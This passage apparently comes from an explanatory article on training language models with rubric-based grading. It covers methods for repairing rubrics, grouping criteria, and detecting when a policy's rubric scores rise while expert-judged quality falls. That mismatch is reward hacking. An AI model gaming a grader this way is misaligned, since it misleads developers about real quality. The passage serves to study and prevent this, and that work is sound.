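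A developer can often repair the rubric or change how training uses it. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that looks for defects and fixes them before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the policy can't adapt to one fixed list.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria that must all be met, to stop easy criteria from making up for a critical one. In the earlier example, a report without a control scored 0.62, while a report with only the control and error bars scored 0.54. If a report must have both the control and error bars to earn their combined seven points, the first report's score falls to 0.46 and the second's stays at 0.54. However, a report with a control but no error bars would then get no credit for the control, so experts should group criteria only when each is worthless without the others.

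A developer also needs to know when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that requires no outside grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had the policy write answers, and measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the policy's answers improved. When training relied on the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing midway, at about the point where scores from the stronger models peaked. Scores from the weak grader kept rising after that point.

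An expert can check more directly by comparing new reports from the policy with older ones, without looking at the rubric. Twenty comparisons of hour-long reports would take about 42 hours, slightly longer than writing the rubric. Spread over 1,000 reports, the rubric and the checks together would take 4.9 minutes of expert time per report. If the expert starts preferring the older reports while the rubric scores keep rising, the developer should stop training and use the expert's reasons to revise the criteria.
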